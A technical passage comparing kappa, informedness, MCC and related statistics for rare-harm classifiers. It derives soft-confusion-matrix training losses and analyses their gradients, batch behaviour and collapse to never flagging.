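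The ratio implied by κ falls as the classifier gets better. It is 16 when κ* is 0.1, about 4 for the network that found the suspicious group (κ = 0.39), and 1.8 when κ* is 0.7, and it approaches 1 as κ* approaches 1. Mao and colleagues prove more generally that maximising a ratio statistic is equivalent to minimising an ordinary sum of losses that depend on the best score the model can reach. A team that trains on κ therefore puts less weight on missed harm as its classifiers improve, which few teams would choose deliberately.

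### The case for each statistic

Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, objects that accuracy, precision, recall and F-measure can't meaningfully compare algorithms unless the experimenter strictly controls both the prevalence and the flag rate. Powers prefers informedness (J) to κ because informedness gives no credit for matching the flag rate to the base rate. Consider two classifiers, each with a J of 0.60, tested on 100,000 messages of which 1,000 are harmful. The first flags 60% of harmful messages and no harmless ones, while the second flags 80% of harmful messages and 20% of harmless ones. Their κ values are 0.75 and 0.06. Among classifiers with the same J, κ is higher for those that lean further toward the common label, which is a drawback in a statistic meant to prevent majority-class collapse. But the second classifier raises 19,800 false alarms to catch 200 more harmful messages,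 and many operators would also consider it far worse.

Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, argue against κ by comparing it with MCC. Both are averages of the same two numbers,

(T − πq)/(π(1 − q)) and (T − πq)/(q(1 − π))

κ is their harmonic mean and MCC is their geometric mean. For classifier A, which catches 95% of harmful messages with a 5% false positive rate, the two numbers are 0.95 and 0.15. A harmonic mean stays closer to the smaller number, which is why A's κ is 0.26 while its MCC is 0.38. The gap widens as the errors become more one-sided, and it can reverse a ranking. A cautious classifier that catches 200 of the 1,000 harmful messages and raises 99 false alarms has a κ of 0.30, above A's, but an MCC of 0.36, below A's.

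Delgado and Tibau conclude that κ can give a worse classifier a higher score, but whether the cautious classifier is worse depends on the relative harm of missed messages and false alarms. Switching to A catches 750 more harmful messages and adds 4,851 false alarms, or about 6.5 for each extra catch. An operator should prefer MCC if they would accept that tradeoff and κ if they wouldn't. Delgado and Tibau look for problems with κ in cases where it disagrees with MCC, so their evidence is less persuasive to someone who has not already accepted MCC as the standard.

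Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews Correlation Coefficient (MCC) is More Informative Than Cohen's Kappa*, also favour MCC, arguing that a classifier must do well on both classes to score highly. They criticise κ for depending on prevalence, though they accept that users can allow for this by looking at the class sizes. MCC also depends on prevalence. With the same recall and false positive rate, A has an MCC of 0.38 when 1% of messages are harmful and 0.90 when half are.

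*Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2021) lists properties that a measure ought to have. κ, MCC and balanced accuracy all give random labels the same expected score whatever the flag rate. Balanced accuracy is not symmetric, because swapping the true and predicted labels changes it. This matters when two annotators label the same messages, but hardly at all when one set of labels is the truth. κ fails strong monotonicity, the requirement that removing an error or adding a correct answer always raises the score. With two classes, some algebra shows that κ fails this requirement only when it is negative, which is of little concern for a classifier that beats chance. Gösgens and colleagues also proved that no two-class measure can combine monotonicity and a constant expected score for random labels with the properties of a distance. MCC does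 best of the three on their list, but none of the listed properties concerns how serious it is to miss a harmful message.

The most recent argument for J comes from a different task. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider judges, usually language models, that label the outputs of other models so that developers can compare how often each model misbehaves. If the true rate of violations is x, the judge reports a rate of

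recall × x + false positive rate × (1 − x)

When two models' true violation rates differ by Δx, the rates a judge reports differ by J × Δx, where J is the judge's informedness, so a judge with a higher J shrinks real differences less. In one example, 83 of 1,000 responses are violations. Judge A catches 63 of them with 133 false alarms, while judge B catches 47 with 69. B has higher accuracy and F1, but A has higher balanced accuracy. Computing κ and MCC from the same counts gives a κ of 0.38 for A and 0.42 for B, and an MCC of about 0.43 for A and 0.42 for B.

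Collot and colleagues then simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that best ranked the models 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores), 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation didn't include κ or MCC. It drew each judge's recall and false positive rate uniformly between 0 and 1, so it provides little evidence about judges with the very low false positive rates needed when violations are rare.

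The argument from J × Δx also leaves out sampling noise. The reported rate is the judge's flag rate q, whose standard error over n responses is √(q(1 − q)/n). Dividing J × Δx by this error gives a quantity proportional to MCC, since MCC equals J times √(π(1 − π)/(q(1 − q))). The judge with the higher MCC is therefore better for detecting a small difference with a limited number of responses. Suppose two models produce harmful messages at rates of 1% and 2%. Classifier A has a higher J than classifier B (0.90 against 0.60), but it needs about 2.7 times as many messages to detect the difference equally reliably, because its false alarms add so much sampling noise. J is a safer guide when violations are common or samples are very large.

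### Letting explicit costs decide

Each of these arguments favours the statistic that suits a particular purpose. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) concludes more generally that the requirements of the problem should determine the measure. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) goes further and scores classifiers on expected cost. The designer assigns a cost to each kind of error, and these costs determine the threshold directly, but only if the model is calibrated. With MCC or an F-measure, the designer has to try many thresholds and keep the best.

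Suppose an operator decides that a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. The threshold is then 1/21, or 0.048, so the operator should flag everything down to the group at 0.15. That produces 1,040 false alarms and 140 misses, which together are equivalent to 3,840 false alarms. Choosing the cut by any of the four statistics gives a worse total, equivalent to 5,560 false alarms for κ and MCC, 5,135 for J and 9,260 for accuracy.

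The argument for using the operator's own error weights is strong for running a finished classifier but weaker for training one. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 items are harmful and a miss counts 20 times as much as a false alarm. Flagging nothing then gives a total penalty of 20,000 and flagging everything gives 99,000, so a model that has learned nothing still does best by flagging nothing. A developer who fears collapse may therefore have good reason to train on informedness (J) and apply the operator's weights afterwards. Someone who can't quantify the weights can at least compare the ratios that the statistics imply, and reject any that are plainly wrong for the harm in question.

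### The kappa paradox

People who use κ to check annotators often distrust it when one label dominates, because two annotators can agree on nearly every item and still have a κ near zero. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this problem in 1990, and researchers now call it the kappa paradox. It arises because the agreement expected by chance approaches 1, so a few disagreements can lower observed agreement to that level.

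κ can be low or uninformative even when raters mostly agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text extraction, one set of quality ratings had a κ of −0.11, although the ratings were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) used five model judges to sort prompts into requests for code and requests for knowledge. In one collection, the consensus label was "code" for all 320 prompts. The judges' average agreement was 98.9%, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of κ for more than two raters, was uninformative. Safety judges sometimes answer "no" to almost everything, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside chance-corrected figures.

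The low values are sometimes justified. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 1,000 messages, with no overlap. They agree on 98% of the messages, but their κ is −0.01. They agree only on harmless messages, so their labels are unfit for training a harm classifier. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which studies social media comments about AI harms, found a κ of exactly 0.000 on subsets where one annotator gave every item the dominant label. An annotator who always gives the same label has zero covariance with any other annotator, just like a classifier that never flags. If the sample contains almost no examples of the rare class, though, a κ near zero doesn't show whether the annotators would recognise one.

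Researchers who want a steadier figure than κ use alternatives that would be harmful as training targets, because they bring back the incentive to never flag anything. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic advice from language models, replaces κ with prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. With two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it is accuracy on a different scale, and a classifier that never flags anything scores 0.98 at 1% prevalence. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits κ on deliberately unbalanced validation sets and uses raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that AC1 calculates expected agreement in a way that is more stable when labels are unbalanced. For two labels, its expected agreement is 2m(1 − m), where m is the average of the two raters' flag rates. This is tiny when flags are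 rare, so a classifier that never flags anything scores 0.99 at the same prevalence.

The paradox is still a practical problem for anyone who trains on κ, because κ changes with prevalence. Classifier A's κ is 0.15 when 0.5% of messages are harmful, 0.26 at 1% and 0.41 at 2%. A rise in κ between two training runs may therefore reflect only a change in the share of harmful messages.

Rebalancing the training data has a larger effect. When half the examples are harmful, κ and J are equal for every classifier, and both are highest at a threshold of 0.5. Raising the harmful share from 1% to 50% multiplies each message's odds of harm by 99, so a probability of 0.5 on the balanced data corresponds to 0.01 on the live stream. A developer who balances the data and then trains on κ has in effect trained on J, and will flag far more messages than with the live κ threshold of 0.353. To keep that live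 threshold, the developer needs to calculate κ at the live prevalence, weighting the examples if the training mix is different.

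## Turning the statistic into a loss that gradient descent can use

At each training step, gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Like accuracy, κ and J computed from hard labels (flagged or not flagged) change only when a message crosses the threshold, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. On a stream of 100,000 messages with 1,000 harmful ones, J jumps by 0.001 when a harmful message crosses and by about 0.00001 when a harmless one does. To train on either statistic, a developer has to replace it with a version that changes smoothly with the weights.

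### Counting probabilities instead of flags

The simplest replacement is a soft confusion matrix, in which each message contributes its predicted probability. A harmful message with a probability of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the true positives and 0.7 to the false negatives. Let r be the average probability over the harmful messages and f the average over the harmless ones. They are the soft versions of recall and the false positive rate. The share of true positives is then T = πr, the flag rate is q = πr + (1 − π)f, and the losses are

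1 − J = 1 − r + f

1 − κ = (π + q − 2T) / (π + q − 2πq)

The second loss is the soft rate of disagreement with the labels divided by the rate expected by chance, which equals 1 − κ. Some developers use log(1 − κ) instead. *Deep and Interpretable Regression Models for Ordinal Outcomes* (Kook, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) attributes this form to de la Torre and colleagues (2018). On a given set of messages, the logarithm changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. By the formula, random prediction gives a logarithmic loss of 0, and the upper limit, log 2, corresponds to a κ of −1, although the documentation of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, describes log 2 as the result of random prediction.

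Abhishek and Hamarneh (2020), in *Matthews Correlation Coefficient Loss for Deep Convolutional Networks*, put the same soft counts into 1 − MCC to train networks that outline skin lesions in photographs. In pseudocode, with `pi` set to the prevalence in live traffic, all four losses take a few lines:

```
p = sigmoid(logits)
r = mean(p[harmful])
f = mean(p[harmless])
q = pi*r + (1 - pi)*f
cov = pi*(1 - pi)*(r - f)

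loss_J        = 1 - (r - f)
loss_kappa    = 1 - 2*cov / (pi + q - 2*pi*q)
loss_logkappa = log(loss_kappa)
loss_MCC      = 1 - cov / sqrt(pi*(1 - pi)*q*(1 - q))
```

A useful test of any implementation is to give every message the same probability, such as 0.1. The loss should be 1, or 0 for the logarithmic version. The κ formula in *Quantum-Driven Multihead Inland Waterbody Detection With Transformer-Encoded CYGNSS Delay-Doppler Map Data* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) fails this test. At 1% prevalence, it produces a κ of about 0.05 when every message is given a probability of 0.1, so a network could improve its score without using the input.

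The network that found the suspicious group gives 2,000 messages a probability of 0.30 and the rest about 0.004. Its hard J is 0 at a threshold of 0.5, but its soft J is 0.17, so the soft loss rewards it for separating the classes. Its soft κ and soft MCC are also 0.17, because its average probability equals the prevalence.

Training on the soft loss pushes those probabilities to 0 or 1, even if they were accurate. Raising the probability of a group of messages changes soft J in proportion to s − π, where s is the share of the group that is harmful. This rate doesn't depend on the current probability, so the loss keeps falling until every group with s above π has a probability of 1 and every other group has 0. At that point this network's soft J is 0.59, the same as its hard J with the suspicious group flagged. Soft κ and soft MCC are also highest when the probabilities are 0 or 1, though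 their cut-offs for s are higher. Kook and colleagues point out that log(1 − κ) is for this reason an improper scoring rule, meaning that inaccurate probabilities can give a lower expected loss than the true ones.

### Making the threshold random

Marchetti, Guastavino and colleagues (2021), in *Score-oriented loss (SOL) functions*, derive soft counts in a different way that gives the developer more control. They treat the threshold as a random number with cumulative distribution function G. A message with probability p is flagged when the threshold falls below p, and the chance of this is G(p). The expected confusion matrix is therefore the soft one with G(p) in place of p. If the threshold is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, G(p) = p and the two matrices are identical.

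Soft J is the average of hard J over all thresholds. On the network with the suspicious group, hard J is 0.59 for any threshold between 0.004 and 0.30 and zero elsewhere, so its average is 0.59 × 0.296, or 0.17, which is exactly the soft J. The two are equal because J is a linear function of the four counts when the class sizes are fixed. κ isn't linear, and its average over all thresholds is 0.12, while the soft κ is 0.17. Training on soft κ therefore only approximates training on the average κ.

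A developer who already knows the operating threshold can concentrate G around it. Marchetti and colleagues used a raised cosine distribution, for which G rises in an S-shape from 0 at μ − δ to 1 at μ + δ. When they trained on F1 to predict high incomes from census data, the best threshold after training tended to fall near the chosen μ, which could avoid a separate search for it. But G is flat outside this range, so a network gets no gradient if all its outputs fall there. With thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8, 17 of 100 training runs got stuck at the start, while none did with the uniform distribution. A harm classifier whose probabilities begin near 0.01 should start with the uniform distribution or another that covers its early outputs.

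*The Multiclass Score-Oriented Loss (MultiSOL) on the Simplex* (Marchetti, Legnaro and Guastavino, 2025) extends the same construction to more than two classes. *Multiclass threshold-based classification* (2025) notes that the equality with the expected score again holds only when the score is linear in the counts.

Expected counts can also be weighted. *Weighted Score-Oriented Losses for Temporally Localized Event Prediction* (Legnaro, Guastavino and Marchetti, 2026) reduces the penalty for a false alarm that comes shortly before a real event. In one setting, an alarm one step early counts as 0.55 of a false alarm and an alarm two steps early as 0.80. The paper also reduces the penalty for a miss if the network gave a stronger alarm just before. A similar weighting might suit a classifier that reads a conversation message by message, where a flag two messages before a threat is useful to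 a reviewer.

### Steepening the sigmoid

Han, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *AnyLoss*, keep the soft counts close to the hard ones by passing each probability through a second, steeper sigmoid before counting:

A(p) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L(p − 0.5)))

If the steepness L is too small, the function doesn't push probabilities towards 0 or 1. For example, L = 5 turns 0.10 into 0.12. If L is too large, the computer rounds A(p) to exactly 1 for confident predictions, and the gradient becomes zero because it contains the factor A(1 − A). In one test with L = 100, the network abruptly stopped learning. Han and colleagues calculated that L must lie between 69.08 and 73.47 to work for probabilities as close to 0 or 1 as 10⁻¹⁵, and chose 73, the largest whole number in that range.

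The upper limit of 73 applies to 64-bit arithmetic. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, 1 + e^(−L/2) rounds to 1 when L is above about 33, so a developer who copies the 64-bit limit may lose the gradient on confident predictions.

A(p) is almost exactly the distribution function of a random threshold centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.025, although Han and colleagues present their method as simpler than a random threshold because it has no distribution to choose. With L at 73, A(p) rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as p goes from 0.47 to 0.53. For the network with the suspicious group, A(0.30) is about 0.0000005, so the loss is nearly as flat as the hard count. The balanced-accuracy version of the loss equals (1 − J)/2, so its gradients are half as large as those of 1 − J.

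### Ordered grades of severity

Some harm classifiers assign a grade instead of a yes or no, such as harmless, mild, serious or severe. Plain κ treats all mistakes alike, whereas weighted kappa penalises distant mistakes more. Number the K grades from 0 to K − 1 and give the mistake of predicting grade j for a message of grade i the quadratic penalty

ω(i, j) = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Vargas, Gutiérrez and Hervás-Martínez (2019), in *Cumulative link models for deep ordinal classification*, trained image classifiers on a loss that divides the average penalty by the penalty expected by chance:

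1 − κ_w = [average over messages of Σⱼ ω(y, j) pⱼ] / [Σᵢ Σⱼ ω(i, j) πᵢ qⱼ]

Here y is the message's true grade, pⱼ is the probability the network gives to grade j, πᵢ is the share of messages whose true grade is i, and qⱼ is the average of pⱼ over all messages. The loss ranges from 0 to 2 and equals 1 for any constant answer. With two grades, it reduces to 1 − κ. The Python library dlordinal provides this loss and its logarithm, with either quadratic penalties or linear penalties of |i − j|/(K − 1).

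Quadratic penalties direct more of the training towards severe harm than linear penalties do. Suppose that 0.7% of messages are mild, 0.2% serious and 0.1% severe. For a classifier that always answers "harmless", the severe messages make up 38% of the total quadratic penalty and 21% of the linear one, although they are a tenth of the harmful messages. Quadratic penalties also encourage hedging. If a message is equally likely to be harmless or severe, predicting "mild" has an average quadratic penalty of 0.28, while predicting either extreme has 0.50. With linear penalties, the average is 0.50 for all three predictions.

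### Batches without a harmful message

Developers usually compute the loss on a small random batch of examples at each step. At 1% prevalence, a batch of 64 has no harmful messages 53% of the time (0.99⁶⁴) and exactly one 34% of the time. When a batch has none, r is an average over no messages, so J is undefined. If the developer also takes π from the batch, the κ loss becomes q/q, which is 1 whatever the network predicts, so the batch contributes nothing to training and the program reports no error.

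J has a clean solution. If π is fixed at its value for the whole dataset, 1 − J is the average over all messages of

(1 − p)/π for a harmful message, and p/(1 − π) for a harmless one

Each term depends on a single message, a property that Legnaro and colleagues call decomposable. At 1% prevalence, the factor is 100 for harmful messages and about 1.01 for harmless ones. A batch with no harmful messages only pushes probabilities down, but the factor of 100 compensates when a harmful message appears. The gradient is noisy but correct on average for any batch size, even a single message. Another unbiased option is to compute r and f from each batch and skip batches with no harmful messages.

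κ and MCC can't be split in this way, because q appears in their denominators and the effect of one false alarm depends on how many other messages the network flags. *Bridging the Gap* (2020), which trains on soft confusion matrices, acknowledges that small batches give biased estimates of such statistics and relies on batches large enough to be representative.

Averaging κ over batches favours classifiers that flag too much. On the whole stream, classifier A, which raises many false alarms, has a κ of 0.26, and the more cautious classifier B has 0.70. In batches of 64 with exactly one harmful message, A's κ averages 0.40 and B's averages 0.59. Most of A's false alarms fall in batches with no harmful messages, where κ is zero anyway, so they don't lower it.

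There are four common ways to deal with this.

**Larger batches.** A batch of 512 messages contains about five harmful ones on average and has none only 0.6% of the time. Larger batches reduce the bias but don't eliminate it, and memory limits their size. Image segmentation largely avoids the problem because every pixel is an example. Abhishek and Hamarneh's batches of 40 images contained about 655,000 pixels. *Operational solar flare forecasting via video-based deep learning* (Guastavino, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) used −J as the loss, with batches of 128 videos. Roughly 3% of the videos preceded a flare of the stronger classes, so fewer than 2% of random batches would contain none of them.

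A developer can use **stratified batches**, each with, say, 8 harmful and 56 harmless messages. J needs no correction, since r and f are averages within each class. κ and MCC would be computed at a prevalence of 12.5% unless the developer supplies the live π, as the pseudocode does. Even then, κ is still somewhat biased because 56 harmless messages give a noisy estimate of f. One pass through 99,000 harmless messages also uses each of the 1,000 harmful ones about 14 times, which makes it easier for the network to memorise them.

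The program can calculate κ and its denominator from moving averages of r and f over recent batches. Holding those two values fixed during each step turns the loss into a weighted sum over messages. The weights follow the relative penalties that κ implies for the two kinds of error, so they match J's weights at the start of training, when κ is 0, and move towards equal weights as the network improves. *Optimizing Non-decomposable Performance Measures* (2015) develops this kind of adaptive linearisation for statistics that are ratios of linear functions of recall and the true negative rate, which include κ when π is fixed. The averages introduce bias because they describe slightly older versions of the network. An average over 100 batches of 64 covers about 64 harmful messages, and a longer one is steadier but more out of date.

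Many programs add a small smoothing constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. dlordinal uses 10⁻¹⁰ by default and TensorFlow 10⁻⁶, and *Extreme-value forest fire prediction* (2026) includes a similar constant in its weighted kappa loss. Such a small constant has almost no effect on κ until the predicted probabilities are also tiny. With J, however, it can restore the incentive to never flag. If a program computes r by dividing the sum of the harmful messages' probabilities by their number plus the constant, r is zero in every batch without harmful messages, but false alarms still lower J there. Only 47% of batches contain harmful messages, so giving every message the same probability c yields an average J of −0.53c. A network that has learned nothing therefore does best by giving every message a probability of zero.

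For training on J, the simplest choice is the sum over messages with a fixed π. For κ, combining stratified batches with running averages at the live prevalence ensures that every batch contains harmful messages and removes most of the noise.

### Adding the statistic to log loss

Many developers keep log loss and add the chance-corrected term to it:

total loss = log loss + w × (1 − κ)

Lin and colleagues did this with w = 1 and batches of 100 to detect rivers and lakes in satellite signals, where land is far more common than water. Abhishek and Hamarneh mention earlier medical-imaging work that combined cross-entropy with measures of overlap for the same kind of imbalance. The log loss term penalises confident mistakes heavily, so it keeps the probabilities away from exactly 0 and 1.

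The weight w determines how far the probabilities move from their true values. This is easiest to calculate with 1 − J as the added term. If a share s of a group of messages is harmful, and the network is free to set the group's probability p, the total loss is lowest where

(p − s) / (p(1 − p)) = w(s − π) / (π(1 − π))

Solving this for the network with the suspicious group gives:

| Weight w | Probability for the suspicious group (30% harmful) | Probability for the rest (0.41% harmful) |
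|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.0041 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.0041 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.0039 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.0026 |

A weight of about 0.03 is enough to lift the suspicious group over 0.5. At a weight of 1, the J term dominates despite the apparently equal weighting, because at 1% prevalence it multiplies each harmful message's error by 100. A sensible search would therefore cover several powers of ten and record log loss alongside J or κ, so that the developer can see how much each gain reduces the accuracy of the probabilities.

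An operator with a firm limit on one kind of error may prefer to set it as a constraint rather than weight the errors. *AP-Perf* (2019) offers a general method for training on statistics that can't be written as sums over individual examples. It can optimise one such statistic while constraining another, such as maximising recall while requiring a minimum precision.

The developer also has to decide when to introduce the new term. *A simple squared-error reformulation for ordinal classification* (2016) compared training on quadratic weighted kappa from the start with switching to it after 150 epochs of log loss. Starting with log loss lets the network learn some useful features before it trains on the noisier κ estimates. But if the developer switches while the network still predicts the base rate for everything, κ training starts from a collapsed network. Waiting until the held-out log loss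 is clearly below 0.056, the loss from always predicting the base rate, is safer. If the loss never falls that far, the developer can add the chance-corrected term from the first step, with a uniform threshold distribution and a small weight that grows during training.

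## What the gradient does once the model has collapsed

A chance-corrected term can move a network out of collapse only through its gradient. When the network gives every message the same score, that gradient is no stronger than the gradient of log loss if the score is the base rate, and weaker if the score is lower. Except for findings credited to named sources, the formulas and figures here are original calculations from the definitions of the losses. Readers can confirm them with a few lines of code that use automatic differentiation.

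### The pull on a single message

Take n messages, with y = 1 for a harmful one and y = 0 for a harmless one. Define the pull on a message as n times the rate at which the loss falls as that message's logit rises. A positive pull means that gradient descent raises the logit. For log loss, the pull is simply

y − p

For the losses 1 − J, 1 − κ and 1 − MCC, it is

J: p(1 − p) × (y − π) / (π(1 − π))

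κ: p(1 − p) × [2(y − π) − κ(1 − 2π)] / (π + q − 2πq)

MCC: p(1 − p) × [(y − π)/√(π(1 − π)q(1 − q)) − MCC × (1 − 2q)/(2q(1 − q))]

The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of the logistic function, which is nearly flat when p is close to 0 or 1. The gradient of log loss contains the same factor, but the slope of the logarithm cancels it. The logarithmic version of the kappa loss, log(1 − κ), divides the gradient of the kappa loss by 1 − κ, so the two losses have the same gradient when κ is zero.

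*Beyond scalar losses* (Lux, Berger and colleagues, 2026) found the same structure in the Dice loss, a soft version of F1 often used to outline tumours in medical scans. Each pixel's gradient is p(1 − p) times a factor that is almost the same for every pixel of a class. *On the dice loss gradient and the ways to mimic it* (Kervadec and de Bruijne, 2023) replaced that factor with two fixed numbers, one per class, and the networks learned about as well. On heart scans, the average overlap with the correct outline was 83.0%, against 82.2% for Dice. If the two numbers are 1/π and 1/(1 − π), this loss becomes soft J, apart from a constant and a change of scale. Research on Dice is therefore useful evidence about soft J's gradient, although Dice does not correct for chance.

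### At the base rate, the four gradients are identical

Suppose the network gives every message the same score c. Then q equals c, and κ and MCC are both zero. The pull of log loss is y − c, and each of the others is y − π times a multiplier:

J: c(1 − c) / (π(1 − π))

κ: 2c(1 − c) / (π + c − 2πc)

MCC: the square root of J's multiplier

If c equals π, all three multipliers are 1, and the gradient on each logit is (y − π)/n for all three losses and for log loss. The gradient on every weight is therefore also the same under all four. A network stuck at 0.01 takes the same first step under plain gradient descent with any of them.

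J and κ give no credit for never flagging, but once the model outputs π for every message, log loss can also improve only by telling messages apart, because π is already its best constant answer. The gradient on a last-layer weight is then the covariance between that weight's feature and the label. If the features have merged, the covariance is zero and none of the four losses can move the weight. In the simplified model that Hong and Ling analysed, a regularisation penalty strong enough to keep a model trained on log loss at the base rate also keeps one trained on a chance-corrected loss there against small disturbances.

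The gradients of soft J and log loss differ once the scores start to spread. The ratio of soft J's gradient to log loss's is p/π for a harmful message and (1 − p)/(1 − π) for a harmless one, so soft J acts like log loss with weights that depend on the current score. At 1% prevalence, a harmful message whose score has risen to 0.10 counts ten times as much as under log loss, while one whose score has fallen to 0.001 counts a tenth as much. Training is therefore faster than under log loss on the kinds of harm that the network has begun to recognise, and slower on the rest.

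The steepened sigmoid of Han and colleagues is an exception, because it adds another slope to the product. At a steepness of 73, J's gradient for a harmful message is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at a score of 0.01 and about 460 at a score of 0.5. This loss can therefore work well for a network that starts near 0.5, but it can't move one that has settled at the base rate.

### Below the base rate, the pull fades

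The table gives the pull on a harmful message at 1% prevalence when every message has the same score.

| Score given to every message | Log loss | MCC | κ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 4.97 | 0.99 | 25.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.98 | 1.65 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

When the model's predicted probability of harm is above the base rate, the chance-corrected losses produce a larger gradient on each harmful message than log loss does. Below the base rate, their gradients shrink, soft J's fastest, while log loss keeps its full strength. A developer who switches from log loss to soft J because the predictions have fallen to 0.0001 makes the gradient on each harmful message 100 times smaller.

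Experiments with absolute error, which is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the true label, show how serious this can be. They are relevant to J because 1 − J is the average absolute error on harmful messages plus the average on harmless ones.

Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, trained image classifiers on absolute error with correct labels. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a new network gives the right class a probability of around 1%, so the factor p(1 − p) leaves almost no gradient. Accuracy reached only 3.69%, against 71.33% for log loss. Rescaling the weights so that examples had enough influence from the start raised accuracy to 70.97%. On a set of web photos with 400 classes, plain absolute error scored 0.25%, exactly the rate for guessing. Soft J's factor of 1/π similarly rescales the weights of harmful messages, but it is fixed, so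 it is too small once scores fall well below π.

A network can also start out in the flat region. In *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth describe an untrained ResNet-50 that gave nearly all the probability to one of ten classes, whatever the image. Log loss corrected this early in training, but the favoured class stayed dominant under a loss with no gradient for examples whose true label had a probability of 0.1 or less.

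Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, which largely offsets any shrinking that affects all messages equally. Kervadec and de Bruijne saw their losses converge at similar speeds with Adam, whereas with plain gradient descent some stalled for a while, probably until the learning rate halved. But Adam can't correct an imbalance between messages in the same batch, so a harmful message scored 0.0001 still contributes much less to the gradient than one scored 0.3.

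Gradients can also become too large. *Unified Focal loss* (2021) describes the Dice gradient as inherently unstable on very unbalanced data because it involves small denominators. MCC has the same problem, since its denominator approaches zero as the flag rate does. If the average score is 0.0001 and MCC is still near zero, a harmful message that scores 0.3 has a pull of about 200, compared with 0.7 under log loss. The denominator of κ never falls below π if the developer fixes π at its live value.

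Training on soft J can also settle in poor solutions, because its loss on a harmful message is S-shaped in the logit and flat at both ends. Log loss, by contrast, is convex in the logit, so its slope gets steeper as a prediction gets worse. In *Cost-Sensitive Regularization for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Eye Fundus Images*, Galdran, Dolz and colleagues (2020) ended up with a poor solution of this kind when they trained networks only on a loss equal, apart from scale, to the numerator of quadratic weighted kappa's loss. The networks put every image into two of the five grades.

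### Nothing brings the flag rate back

The network adds the same output bias to every logit, so the pull on the bias is the average pull over all messages. At a constant score c, this average is π − c for log loss, which moves the score back toward π whether it is too low or too high. For the chance-corrected losses, the average is zero at every c because y − π averages to zero. Every constant score has a J of 0, so the loss is the same at every c.

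Liu, Dolz and colleagues (2021) derived a broader form of this contrast in *The Hidden Label-marginal Biases of Segmentation Losses*. They showed that log loss splits approximately into a term for matching the labels and a term that grows as the predicted class shares depart from the true ones. The second term is exact for constant answers. For example, a constant score of 0.001 gives a log loss of 0.070, which is 0.014 above the minimum. In the Dice loss, they found a term that favours extreme shares, with every pixel in one class. Soft J is the same for every constant answer, so it favours neither the true shares nor extreme ones.

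Chance then strongly affects where the score goes. With π fixed, a batch without harmful messages lowers the bias and a batch with several raises it. These changes cancel on average, but their running total drifts randomly. Each change is proportional to c(1 − c), so the changes shrink as the score nears 0 or 1, and a network that reaches either end tends to stay there for a long time.

Liu and colleagues address this by adding a penalty on the gap between predicted and target class shares. For a harm classifier trained on soft J, the penalty should be small or temporary. The threshold that maximizes J usually flags a share of examples far above π, so a strong penalty would work against maximizing J.

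### Confident mistakes and wrong labels

Log loss and soft J differ most on messages that the network gets badly wrong. Under log loss, a message labelled harmful has a pull of 1.00 at a score of 0.0001 and 0.50 at a score of 0.5. Under soft J, its pull is 0.01 at the lower score and 25 at the higher one. Confident false alarms also have little pull under soft J. A harmless message with a score of 0.999 has a pull of −0.001, compared with −1.00 under log loss.

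This helps when the labels are wrong. *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (2019) points out that models generally give mislabelled examples a low probability for their given label. Log loss puts the most weight on such examples, while absolute error puts the most on those with probabilities near 0.5. Ou and Zhang measured the effect on ten classes of photos with human labelling errors. Training on these labels instead of clean ones lowered accuracy by 28.5 points under log loss and by 10.4 under absolute error. Correctly labelled examples had about half the average weight of mislabelled ones under log loss, and 1.3 times their weight under absolute error. However, very long training on absolute error eventually fitted the wrong labels too.

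Chance correction also protects against some labelling errors. *Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2019) takes each example's loss and subtracts the loss on a randomly paired input and label. If the loss counts errors, the result is the numerator of κ with its sign reversed. Labelling errors that are random within each class multiply this numerator by a constant, so they don't change the ranking of classifiers. The same is true of J. If annotators mark 1% of harmless messages as harmful, every classifier's measured J falls by about half, but the best classifier still scores highest. Real annotators make more mistakes on borderline messages, which violates the assumption that errors are random within each class.

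Liu and Guo's method can also use log loss. The average loss is then the negative of the covariance between label and logit, and the pull is y − π at every score, so it never fades. But when the model gives every input the same score, the loss still has no pull on the flag rate, and nothing in it stops the logits from growing without limit.

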